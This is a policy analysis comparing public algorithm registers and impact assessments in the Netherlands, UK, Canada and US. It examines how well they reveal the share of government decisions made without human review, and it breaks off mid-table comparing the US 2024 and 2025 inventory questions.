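Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study, as Peljto and colleagues summarise it, remains the most direct research on how the register works in practice. Besides the many municipalities without any records, she found that only 5% of records included a fundamental rights assessment, which examines how an algorithm could affect rights such as equal treatment. (This 5% has nothing to do with the Court of Audit's.)

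Organisations may have done the assessment in some of the other 95% of cases without recording it, because the standard's fields for naming assessments and for explaining why there were none are both optional. Of ten consecutive records in the Algorithm Register with changes between 7 and 16 April 2026, seven had an empty assessment field, including the record for the high-risk recruitment system. The other three named a data protection assessment. The sample is tiny and not random, but it shows no sign of a great improvement since Nieuwenhuizen's study.

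Nieuwenhuizen also saw value in registration, calling it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because it prompts civil servants to reflect. She concluded that if the aim is outside accountability, the register should be written for the intermediaries who scrutinise government on the public's behalf. The reflection that registration prompts could also bias an estimate based on the register. A civil servant who has to describe human intervention may discover that there is none and introduce a check. Registered systems would then have more human review than unregistered ones, partly because they were registered, and an estimate that extended their figures to the rest of government would undercount decisions made without human review.

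In a survey of users by the Algoritmeregister, the first item on the list of requested improvements was fewer empty and badly completed fields. Respondents also named content quality among the main challenges in developing the register further.

The interior ministry asked the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal auditor, to examine the quality and completeness of the records. In December 2025 the ministry expected the review to finish in the second quarter of 2026 and promised to share the results with parliament. "Completeness" could mean that every field is filled in or that every algorithm has a record, and a reliable estimate requires both. The review of quality is more valuable, provided that the auditors compare what agencies write about human intervention with what their staff do. Checking for empty fields takes much less work, but SVB's text on fines would have passed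 that check.

MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (16 March 2026) reported the AP's finding that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms. In the register, this mistake could move a high-risk AI system into one of the two lower categories, so it would no longer be among the systems ministries promised to register first. It would also hide part of any shift from written rules to learned models. The reported finding doesn't include an error rate, so nobody can correct the register's totals for these mistakes.

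Reading the technical texts would catch some of these cases, because agencies should state there whether an algorithm is self-learning. But that term is ambiguous. An agency could truthfully describe a model as "not self-learning" if it learned its rules from old case files and has not changed since.

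## The UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard: scope, exemptions and fields

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), British government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, using a template that includes a field for how much each tool is used. The Netherlands has neither the duty nor the field. The records go into a public repository on GOV.UK, the government's website, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the science and technology ministry, runs the scheme. In places, the British records are a much better source than the Dutch ones for estimating the share of decisions made without human review. However, departments can withhold the usage figure, and the duty covers less of the public sector than it might seem.

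### Who has to publish

The standard dates from November 2021 and was voluntary until February 2024, when it became mandatory for central government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. All ministerial and non-ministerial departments must publish records. Arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, must do so only if they provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service are in scope, for example. The National Infrastructure Commission probably isn't, and neither is any organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Government Digital Service began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC, and left the other departments and the arm's-length bodies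 for a second phase.

According to Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, the mandate excludes English local government, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies. Some councils publish records anyway, such as Camden in London, which has one for a tool that finds tenants who are falling behind on rent. An estimate based on these records should still divide only by central government decisions. Most councils have no records, so including every council's parking fines and housing decisions in V would understate the unreviewed share.

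Enforcement is mild. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), an organisation seeking approval for certain digital spending must explain how it is meeting the commitment, but answering "no" doesn't lead to automatic rejection. Elena Hess-Rheingans of GDS, who was responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will send in their records straight away.

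### Which tools are in scope

A tool needs a record if it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool that meaningfully assists a decision, such as by scoring applications or sorting them into queues, can qualify even if it doesn't make the decision. "Public effect" covers effects on people's rights, finances or eligibility for a programme. The decisions must concern particular people, organisations or groups, so a model that forecasts overall demand for a service is normally out of scope.

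The same software may need a record for one use but not for another. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if a department uses it on archive documents, but it may need one if the department uses it on application forms, because misreading someone's handwriting could affect whether the application succeeds.

This is a sensible test for transparency, but it produces a mixed list. *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* lists the 14 records that the government released on 17 December 2024. They included several chatbots, a pension calculator and an assistant for planning school lessons. Only one, for a Home Office tool that routes visa applications, was clearly about administrative decisions. In the same press release, the government claimed the records show that trained staff make the final decision whenever civil servants use a tool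 to decide faster. That is the government's interpretation of its own records, and at least one later record does not fit it easily. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a tool that lets the energy department issue rebates automatically, with no action by the recipient.

A bigger worry is that departments may leave out simple software, because the policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms" but doesn't define "complex". A department could conclude in good faith that a program that fines everyone who files a form late isn't complex and needs no record. Leaving it out could hide most of the unreviewed decisions, as with the fines system in the earlier example. The guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), reduces this risk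 somewhat by treating how a tool is used as typically more relevant than its complexity.

The duty to publish a record starts when a tool reaches a public pilot or full operation. If a department later retires the tool, it should mark the tool's record as retired. Dutch organisations needn't list retired systems, so the British rule is better for measuring change. But it only captures change from the first record onwards, so a program that a department replaced in 2019 will not appear.

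### What departments may withhold

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information from a public body. A department has to imagine that someone has requested a full internal record of the tool under the Act. If it would release the whole record, it publishes everything. If it would black out some passages, it removes them or makes them vaguer. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing.

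The usual grounds for exemption are national security, law enforcement, commercial harm and gaming, where people change their behaviour to get past a check. The policy discourages departments from applying the commercial ground too broadly, on the view that companies selling algorithms to government should be comfortable with this much openness. Departments also can't claim an exemption because a record would take too much work, although cost is a valid reason to refuse an ordinary information request.

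Where a whole field is exempt, the policy recommends marking it as exempt and giving a reason. This is more useful than the empty fields in Dutch records because it shows that the department chose to withhold an answer. Vague answers aren't marked this way, so a reader can't tell whether the department was being cautious or careless. Tools kept entirely secret have no published record. The government expects them to be unusual, but they are presumably concentrated in areas such as border control and fraud detection, where decisions can greatly affect people.

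According to the guidance, information about how a tool fits into the overall decision process may be safe to release even when its technical design isn't. As in the Netherlands, the exemptions should therefore rarely stop a department from describing human review.

### Who writes and checks a record

Each department under the mandate names a single point of contact, who identifies the tools in scope and makes sure someone writes a record for each. The writer collects information from the staff who use the tool, the data scientists who built it and any outside supplier. Once the information has been collected, writing the record takes about three to five hours. Lawyers, senior managers and the communications team may then have to approve the text. The guidance recommends involving communications staff because a record may attract media attention, but the prospect of that attention also gives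 them a reason to prefer reassuring wording.

The ATRS team at GDS checks each record before publication to make sure that a general reader can follow it and that the department has completed all applicable fields. This is a better check than the Dutch website's automatic test of whether six fields are empty. However, according to the guidance, the review is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", and the procedure does not include comparing the description of human review with what officials do.

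The guidance recommends that teams check their published records every few months. GOV.UK archives dated copies of earlier versions, so a researcher could see when a department rewrote its account of human review. A rewritten account would not necessarily mean that the department had changed how its staff review decisions.

### The fields that matter for an estimate

The template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public, and Tier 2 gives more detail for specialists such as journalists and researchers. The fields most relevant to estimating the share of decisions made without human review are in Tier 2.

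| Field | What the department describes | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Process integration | How the tool fits into the wider decision process | Shows whether the tool decides, recommends or ranks |
| Human review (formerly "human decisions and review") | What people decide and how they review cases | Main evidence for the fraction unreviewed |
| Frequency and scale of usage | For example, decisions per month or people using the tool | Possible decision volume |
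| Appeals and review | How the public can challenge a decision | Covers what happens afterwards, so it is not evidence of human review |
| Previous process | How the office worked before the tool | May reveal a change in human review |

Only the scale field is meant for a count of uses. An early version, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), required departments to describe human decisions and appeals but did not mark frequency of usage as required. The current instructions on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) page, last updated in May 2025, are to complete all sections. The early version also let departments report either decisions per month or citizens interacting with the tool. These are different units, since a conversation with a chatbot counts as an interaction but not as a decision.

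The guidance illustrates the fields with an invented council that uses software to assign children to secondary schools, making about 3,000 decisions a year. Staff "sense check" the allocations and can override them before families hear the result. This example is much more useful for measurement than the Dutch traffic lights, because it concerns decisions about people and includes a number. But the fraction of decisions that go unreviewed is still unclear, because a sense check of 3,000 places might involve opening every child's file or looking at a map for anything odd.

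The imaginary council also counts how many decisions officials override and how many appeals succeed. If real departments did the same and published the figures, they would start to fill the gap that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found in every repository.

Searching the text for key words can mislead. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human involvement" for a person's role while a decision is being made and "human intervention" for a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision, but departments don't necessarily follow this usage. Field numbers can also mislead, because they can differ between versions of the template. In two records that the benefits department published less than seven weeks apart, field 3.2 is "Provided information" in one and "Human review" in the other.

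### Two benefits records

Both records come from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published on 16 December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines the advance.

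DWP writes that there is "always a human intervention and decision" and, under appeals, that a human makes all payment decisions. But in the field on model performance, it compares the waiting time for high-risk requests with that for requests "that are approved automatically". Most likely, a person decides every request the model refers, and many of the others are approved without human review. Staff may also approve those others, however, in which case "automatically" would only mean without an extra fraud check.

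DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. If officials had reviewed 10% of them, a proportion invented for illustration, 1.26 million would have been unreviewed. If a human makes every payment decision, none would have been. In either case, only people decline requests, so no claimant would have lost an advance because of the model alone.

The figure of 1.4 million comes from the field on the tool's benefits. DWP withheld the scale field and 16 others, including the model's version number, under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which concerns law enforcement. The figure counts advances paid, so it leaves out requests that officials declined, and it doesn't show how many requests the model assessed or referred. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says the model profiled around one million people in a year.

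The DWP record is more convincing on the quality of review. DWP mixes the high-risk requests with a control group and doesn't show employees the risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral, so they can't defer to the rating. This is about as strong as written evidence of real human review can be, but it applies only to the requests that reach a person.

DWP adds, under "previous process", that it used to require all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The model and other fraud controls then allowed a "targeted" approach. If the other advances do go through automatically, the record directly describes a rise in the unreviewed share of decisions in one service. A trend estimate needs this kind of evidence, but the record doesn't date the change. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost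 of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, dates the program to 2021, four years before its record appeared.

DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* record, published on 30 October 2025, covers a tool that flags messages in which a claimant may be at risk of harm. DWP fills in the scale field here, giving around 2 million messages a month. It states that an agent always determines the next steps and that staff also review unflagged messages. It enters "N/A" under appeals. Staff have good reason to keep reading every message, since in 2024 the tool caught about 80% of urgent messages and only about 15% of its flags were correct.

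Flagging a message does not determine anyone's rights, so none of these 24 million uses a year is an administrative decision. Entering the figure in the formula as a decision volume would give the message tool about 17 times the weight of all Universal Credit advances. DWP published the scale of use for this tool but withheld it where there are decisions to count. Counting the records with a number in the scale field would therefore overstate how often the repository supplies a usable decision volume.

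### Immigration tools and the role of officials

The visa-routing tool in the December 2024 release, CARS(V), identifies which visitor applications are likely to be complex and sorts them for people to decide. The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Family Migration)* (2025), the staff guidance for a related tool, describes how the result determines which grade of decision maker handles an application. Nominally, then, a person reviews every case, although an application classed as simple may well get a quicker review. Staff already had guidance for the visitor tool, the Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits)* (2023), in May 2023, 19 months before the record was published.

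Campaigners dispute how much officials contribute when other Home Office tools make recommendations. One such tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making information requests before it received some details, as it recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*. In August 2025 it complained to the data protection regulator about IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that human involvement often appears limited, partly because of unclear guidance and design "nudges". If that is right, a record could correctly name an official as the decision maker and still give a false impression of human review. However, the complaint presents only one side's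 case and doesn't estimate the share of decisions made without human review.

Asylum casework raises a different difficulty, because the ATRS template has no field for what material an official opened. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* criticises two tools built on the language model GPT-4o, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that answers questions about country policy. The group argues that new text from a model can omit facts that matter to a claim. The minister, Alex Norris, replied for the government that the summary tool keeps a "human in the loop", is only an aid and cannot be used to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Even if he is right about who decides, his reply does not answer the objection, since a caseworker who reads only a summary has examined less of the case than one who reads the interview.

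### The pledge for the end of 2025

In its roadmap for digital government, the Government Digital Service committed to publishing records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year. The commitment excluded arm's-length bodies. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that the government met the commitment and that the repository held 125 records when the post was written.

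The pledge measured departments against their own lists, so the result isn't a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, although GDS describes it as one. For example, a department with 20 tools in scope that had identified only ten by March 2025 could fulfil the pledge by publishing ten records, which would cover half its tools. The pledge also didn't cover tools that departments found or introduced later. The Home Office finished rolling out its asylum policy search tool in July 2025 and its summary tool in April 2026, so whether the pledge applied to them depends on whether officials had listed earlier versions by the cut-off.

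Leaving out the arm's-length bodies matters more for decisions than for policy papers, because many of these bodies exist to deal with the public. Some of their tools have records in the repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, including tools that assess the risk of reoffending among people supervised by the prison and probation service. But the pledge does not guarantee that such a body has registered its other tools.

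Ministers' claims have been more cautious than those in the roadmap. When Ian Murray was asked in February 2026 whether the government keeps a register of AI systems, he pointed to the ATRS and described a "phased mandatory rollout" with more records to come (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). DWP told Parliament in April 2025 that it was still finalising its records (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). Its record on advances appeared two weeks before the deadline.

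GDS also reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but its roadmap gives no findings. The *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for January to March doesn't mention the evaluation, and GDS's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* lists no evaluation report. A study of public trust wouldn't necessarily test whether the records describe human review accurately.

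A separate review may change the fields more. The science ministry worked with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for AI expertise, to get outside feedback on the standard, and the government is considering the recommendations for a future update. The government is also weighing transparency against cyber threats, and departments could withhold more fields as a result.

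## Canada's impact assessments and AI Register

Canada publishes two sources on automation in its federal government. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire that departments must complete and publish for each automated decision system, and the score determines whether the system may decide without an official. The AI Register, released in November 2025, lists AI systems of all kinds, including many that are not used in decisions about people. An AIA is usually more useful than a register entry for estimating the share of decisions made without human review, because departments have to describe the decision and the system's part in it. However, the AIA rules exclude many routine decisions.

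### When departments complete an AIA

A department should complete the questionnaire twice, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the scheme. The department first completes it at the start of the design phase, to find out which requirements the project must meet, and again just before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. It then publishes the final version in English and French on the federal Open Government Portal.

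Departments must also review their AIAs on a schedule and update them when a system's functions or scope change. If a department let a program settle cases that officials used to check, the published AIA should change too. This makes AIAs more promising than Dutch records for measuring trends, but the dates on the portal are only weak evidence of such changes. For example, the Government of Canada lists the AIA for sorting overseas visitor visa applications with a release date in January 2022 and a modification date in January 2025. The modification could be a new approval rule or just a corrected keyword.

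### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of those points and questions about impact for up to 52. The "decision" area has a single question worth up to 8 points, less than 5% of the maximum, so a system's score depends far more on the data it uses than on the kind of decision it makes.

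Answers about safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy checks can earn a department up to 77 mitigation points. If it earns at least 62 of them (80%), its raw score is reduced by 15%; otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of the raw maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

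Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, cover a machine-learning model that predicts whether recalculating an old employment insurance claim would change the claimant's benefit. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. Its maximum scores were probably 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, the figures in an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

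1. The risk answers add up to 30 points.
2. The mitigation answers add up to 29 points out of 46, or 63%. This is below 80%, so the department gets no deduction.
3. The final score is 30 out of 126, or about 24%, which is Level I.

One different answer would have raised the insurance model's level. The department answered "no" when asked whether the system makes decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion, which added no points. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the immigration department answered "yes" to the same question for two work permit tools and got 4 points, even though those tools only follow rules that its staff wrote. Another 4 points would have taken the insurance model to 27% and Level II, where outside experts must review the project, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The "no"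 is defensible because a benefit calculation has one right answer, although the model predicts that answer from past claims instead of calculating it.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For risk questions, this counts an unknown risk as a low one and lowers the level. For mitigation questions, an unknown safeguard earns no points, which raises the level only if the missing points would have taken the department past the 80% threshold. On balance, the rule probably biases scores downwards.

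### Which levels allow a system to decide alone

In the April 2023 version of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the Government of Canada attached these requirements to the four levels:

| Level | Score | Can the system decide without an official? | Peer review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Yes | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Yes | At least one expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | None |
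| III | 51–75% | No, a human must make the final decision | At least two experts, or an article | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | No, a human must make the final decision | At least two experts, or an article | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the amendments in *Progress on AI in government* mentions transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but no change to which levels allow a system to decide alone. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept that cutoff between Levels II and III.

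The draft was more specific about what officials do. At Levels I and II, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". Only the wording for Levels III and IV meets the definition of human review used here, which excludes spot checks and an unused power to override. The 2023 wording for the upper levels is weaker because an official who signs whatever the system recommends has arguably still made the final decision.

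At Level III, an official has to make every final decision, so a department that wants to automate those decisions has a strong reason to stay below that level. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself. In an invented example, a system with 95 points out of 169 scores 56%, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the 15% deduction lowers the score to about 81, or 48%. The system is then at Level II and can decide alone. The same deduction would bring any raw score from 87 to 99 below Level III. A department could therefore become able to remove the official partly by documenting its other safeguards well.

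The published AIAs contain no direct evidence that departments adjust their answers for this purpose. IRCC received 4 points for saying that the stakes of work permit decisions are very high, and another 3 for intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. But it rated the effect on people's rights and economic interests as little or none, reasoning that the tools can't refuse anyone. This approach scores the tool's contribution instead of the whole decision, and would give a low score to almost any system that only approves applications.

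The level also says little about who decides. In 2023 a member of parliament asked the immigration department about AIAs, and its reply, published as IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), listed seven, all at Level II. One covered a tool for analysing fraud trends, and another covered a program that gives final approval to some applications under an emergency travel measure for Ukrainians. Anyone who used the level to code for human review would have to give both systems the same code.

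### What published AIAs say about who decides

The written answers are more useful than the score, although they can conflict with the tick boxes. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada explains that employment insurance claims have generated about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. Its model, developed for terminated or dormant claims, predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change, giving officers more time for the others. Officers check a random selection of the no-change cases and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

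The department nevertheless ticked "partial automation", which the form describes as "supporting an officer". That fits the cases the model passes to an officer. But if the department closes the rest based on the prediction, as the description suggests, no officer examines most of them, and a count based on the tick box would miss these unreviewed decisions.

These closures can hurt claimants. The worst case, according to the department, is that someone who should get a higher benefit is wrongly classed as "no change". The department says the model is 90% accurate in identifying unchanged claims, but doesn't make clear whether 90% of its "no change" labels are correct or whether it finds 90% of the claims that really don't change. If the former, about 10,000 of a hypothetical 100,000 cases closed this way should have led to a different benefit, higher or lower. The questionnaire the department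 used has no question about how many decisions the system makes. The 300,000 figure doesn't provide that number because it covers all recalculations, not just those the model handles.

IRCC splits work permit decisions into two parts. Its tools can approve the eligibility of routine applicants for extensions or post-graduation permits. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada, for instance on security or health grounds, and makes the final decision. Only officers can refuse an application. Work permit decisions made this way count as reviewed under the definition used here.

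How much of the application the officer examines is less clear. IRCC states that officers must review all relevant information in the file and that every application gets an individual assessment. It also expects the tools to free officers for other cases, which would be difficult if they repeated the eligibility check every time. Officers probably examine admissibility closely and eligibility only when something seems wrong. An estimate that counts only final decisions would put the unreviewed fraction at 0, while one that counts eligibility as a separate decision could put it well above 0.

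The visitor visa system works similarly. When the department extended it to all applications from outside Canada, IRCC (2022) announced that officers would continue to make the final decision on every application and that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusing it. This is good evidence that officers decide refusals, but it doesn't show how closely they look at a file before approving it when the system has already found it eligible.

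Some software only prepares material for officials to read. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a tool that summarises employers' applications to hire foreign workers describes it as "not a decision-making tool" and requires officers to examine all relevant information independently. On paper, this wording answers the objection critics raised to the British asylum summaries. The department would have to measure whether busy officers go back to the original documents.

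Departments may already have some of the data needed to estimate how much human review takes place. In the AIAs for work permits and employment insurance, both departments said that officials can override the system, that they log overrides, and that an audit trail records every decision or recommendation. Published override rates would show how often officials disagree with the software, although a low rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody checks its output. The November 2024 draft of the directive would have required departments to document overrides and use them to find problems, but not to publish the numbers.

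### Decisions that need no AIA

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. The directive also excludes national security systems and systems from before April 2020 that departments haven't significantly modified since.

A system that performs a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, also needs no AIA because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. A program that summarises a client's file for an official does need one. This is nearly the opposite of what is needed to estimate unreviewed decisions, because AIAs cover many systems that only assist officials but can omit simple programs that settle cases without an official involved.

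Immigration shows the effect of the 2020 cut-off. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine automated decision-making models. Seven approve only part of an application and leave the final decision to an officer. The other two can give final approval on their own in some cases. One handles applications under the temporary measure for Ukrainians and has an AIA. The other handles the electronic travel authorization, a permit that most visa-exempt visitors need to fly to Canada. It has no AIA because the department developed it before the requirement existed.

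An estimate based only on AIAs would therefore include the temporary Ukrainian measure but omit the permanent travel authorization system, which also makes final decisions. When the Ukrainian measure ended, the estimate would show unreviewed immigration approvals falling to zero, even though the travel authorization system kept approving applications automatically. An estimate limited to refusals would be less affected, because neither system is described as refusing applications automatically.

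The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of Canada's algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) evaluate systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). That could mean that immigration is unusually automated, or that IRCC is unusually careful about publishing. IRCC told parliament that it had published more AIAs than any other department and that a government management review had given it a perfect score for complying with the directive. It could receive that score without an AIA for its travel authorization system because the directive doesn't apply to that system. Whatever the reason for IRCC's large share, applying its proportions to benefits or licensing would be a mistake.

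Outside immigration, few known tools have a published AIA. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites an academic register in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. Some of those tools may be exempt, so the 4% is not a compliance rate.

### How the government assembled the AI Register

The AI Register does not score the systems it lists, and listing has no legal consequences for them. An entry on the OECD's AI website describes the register as a "minimum viable product", an early version for gathering feedback. The government compiled it from existing material, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

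This was a quick way to build a broad list, but the list depends on what people had already asked. A system that interested a journalist or a member of parliament was more likely to be documented than one that nobody had noticed. Because the compilers used AIAs as a source, finding a system in both the AIAs and the register is weak evidence that the register is complete.

A register of AI can also miss unreviewed decisions that AIAs cover. In its 2023 reply to parliament, IRCC classed four of its seven assessed systems as using AI and three as not. Those three included the work permit tools and the program that approves some Ukrainian applications outright. If the compilers followed this classification, the AI Register would omit the Ukrainian program, the only assessed immigration system that gives final approval.

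### What the AI Register contains about officials

Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 organisations. The Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most have no entry, though some may use no AI. The researchers counted the structured fields and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about algorithms, bureaucratic processes and human discretion. One researcher did the first round of coding and settled unclear cases with the other three. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the field counts are more reliable than the coding of the descriptions.

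About 39% of the register's 409 systems, or some 160, were in production, while 44% were still in development. Counting every entry as a working system would give more than twice the true number.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. This figure describes who operates the software, and internal systems can still affect citizens' rights. For example, border officers use a tool to match travellers against lists, which affects the travellers. The employment insurance model is also an internal tool. Das and colleagues found it in the register, where its description mentions identifying cases in which recalculation would change nothing. Leaving out internal systems would remove some of the most relevant entries.

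Personal data may be a better filter, because a system that uses none is very unlikely to decide an individual's benefit. About 88 of the systems (21.4%) use personal information. But almost a quarter of the entries don't specify their data, and decisions about companies may not involve personal information, so this filter can only produce a shortlist for closer reading.

Das and colleagues list fields including the system's users, status, capabilities, data sources, intended results and developer, but mention none for human review or the number of decisions. Information about officials' involvement is mostly in the free text and is uneven. The entry for a border agency tool that automates part of security screening makes clear that people make the final decisions. Another border tool, Fuzzy Search, uses 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register, to produce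 ranked matches and security flags. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search.

The description of a system for issuing social insurance numbers is even harder to code. According to Das and colleagues, the system uses computer vision to verify identity documents "when certain criteria are met", a phrase they object plays down uncertainty about whether a document is genuine. The bigger problem for an estimate is that the description doesn't establish whether the system then issues the number itself or passes the verified application to an employee.

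Das and colleagues argue that, through such gaps, the register presents AI as reliable tools rather than as part of decisions that people might want to contest, and so influences what the public can hold the government to account for. This criticism may expect too much of an inventory whose compilers called it an early version. Still, the register's emphasis on efficiency makes measurement harder, because "reduce workload" in an entry could mean that officials read each file faster or that they no longer read some files at all.

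Even well-known tools can be hard to find in the register. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, which IRCC uses in processing visitor visas, study permits and work permits, though they say it might appear under another name. IRCC's public list of technologies includes a processing aid, presumably Chinook, that gathers application information into one spreadsheet for officers. IRCC says this tool neither makes nor recommends decisions, so its absence from the register wouldn't directly change a count of automatic decisions. The absence would still matter for judging human review, because the spreadsheet may determine how much of each application an officer sees.

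## The US inventory, the EU database and how registers compare

In 2024 the US government asked its agencies whether their AI could carry out a decision without direct human involvement, which is close to what an estimate of the unreviewed share needs. It had dropped the question a year later. Public bodies in the 27 EU countries will be legally required to register high-risk AI systems in an EU database, but the public won't be able to see the entries for police and migration systems. Neither source has a field for the number of decisions.

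### Who reports in the United States

According to FAS's *Emerging Technology*, President Trump created the inventory by executive order in 2020, and Congress later made it a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them in machine-readable form by 28 January 2026. Government Executive (2026) reported that the combined list has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies.

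Each record covers a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so an agency that uses one model for three purposes could reasonably enter it three times.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't report to the US inventory, and other agencies leave out national security systems. Research is exempt too, unless the AI already controls or significantly influences an outcome for individuals. That exception is sensible for counting decisions. Agencies can withhold from the public version whatever freedom of information law protects, but OMB doesn't let them withhold information just to avoid embarrassment.

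Simple software is probably the largest gap in the US inventory. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded systems that follow only human-written rules. As in Canada, this leaves out the kind of system most likely to decide large numbers of cases without human review.

Since 2025, agencies have also been able to report each of 20 common uses of commercial AI as a single combined line, including drafting documents, sorting incoming email and summarising long reports. OMB allows this because so much office software now contains AI. But if an official reads a summary instead of a claimant's file, that use could be reported on the same line as routine summarising, unless the agency classes it as high-impact.

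### Human review and the high-impact label

OMB reserves its strictest rules for high-impact AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026), a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something such as a person's access to employment. The label doesn't mean that the system decides alone. The IRS, for example, applies it to tools that help select its workload.

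In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, said that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Under this reading, AI that screens résumés is generally not high-impact when the deciding official examines the underlying record and doesn't rely solely on the AI's summary. OPM's standard is close to the definition of human review used here.

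It also makes the label hard to use as evidence. A use may lack the label because it has no serious consequences for anyone, or because it has serious consequences but an official checks every case. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If they now follow his advice, the number of high-impact hiring uses will fall without any official working differently. An agency that wrongly believes its officials review the cases will also drop the label, and so skip the questions that might have exposed the mistake.

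Agencies differ a great deal in how often they apply the label, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. Some of this variation must reflect the agencies' work, since a benefits agency affects individuals more directly than a space agency does. The rest comes from differences in judgement, and the two can't be separated using the inventory.

### How the questions changed

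FedScoop, which obtained the 2025 instructions, reported that they broadly resemble the Biden administration's but are shorter. Some of the cuts affected the fields that would be most useful for estimating how many decisions are made without human review.

| Matter | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the risk questions | Uses that affect rights or safety | Deployed high-impact uses |
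| Decisions without people | Whether the AI can carry out a decision or action "without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety | No question |
| Human alternative | Whether people can opt out of the AI in favour of one | No question |
| Appeals | Whether there is a fallback and escalation process | Whether there is an appeal process |
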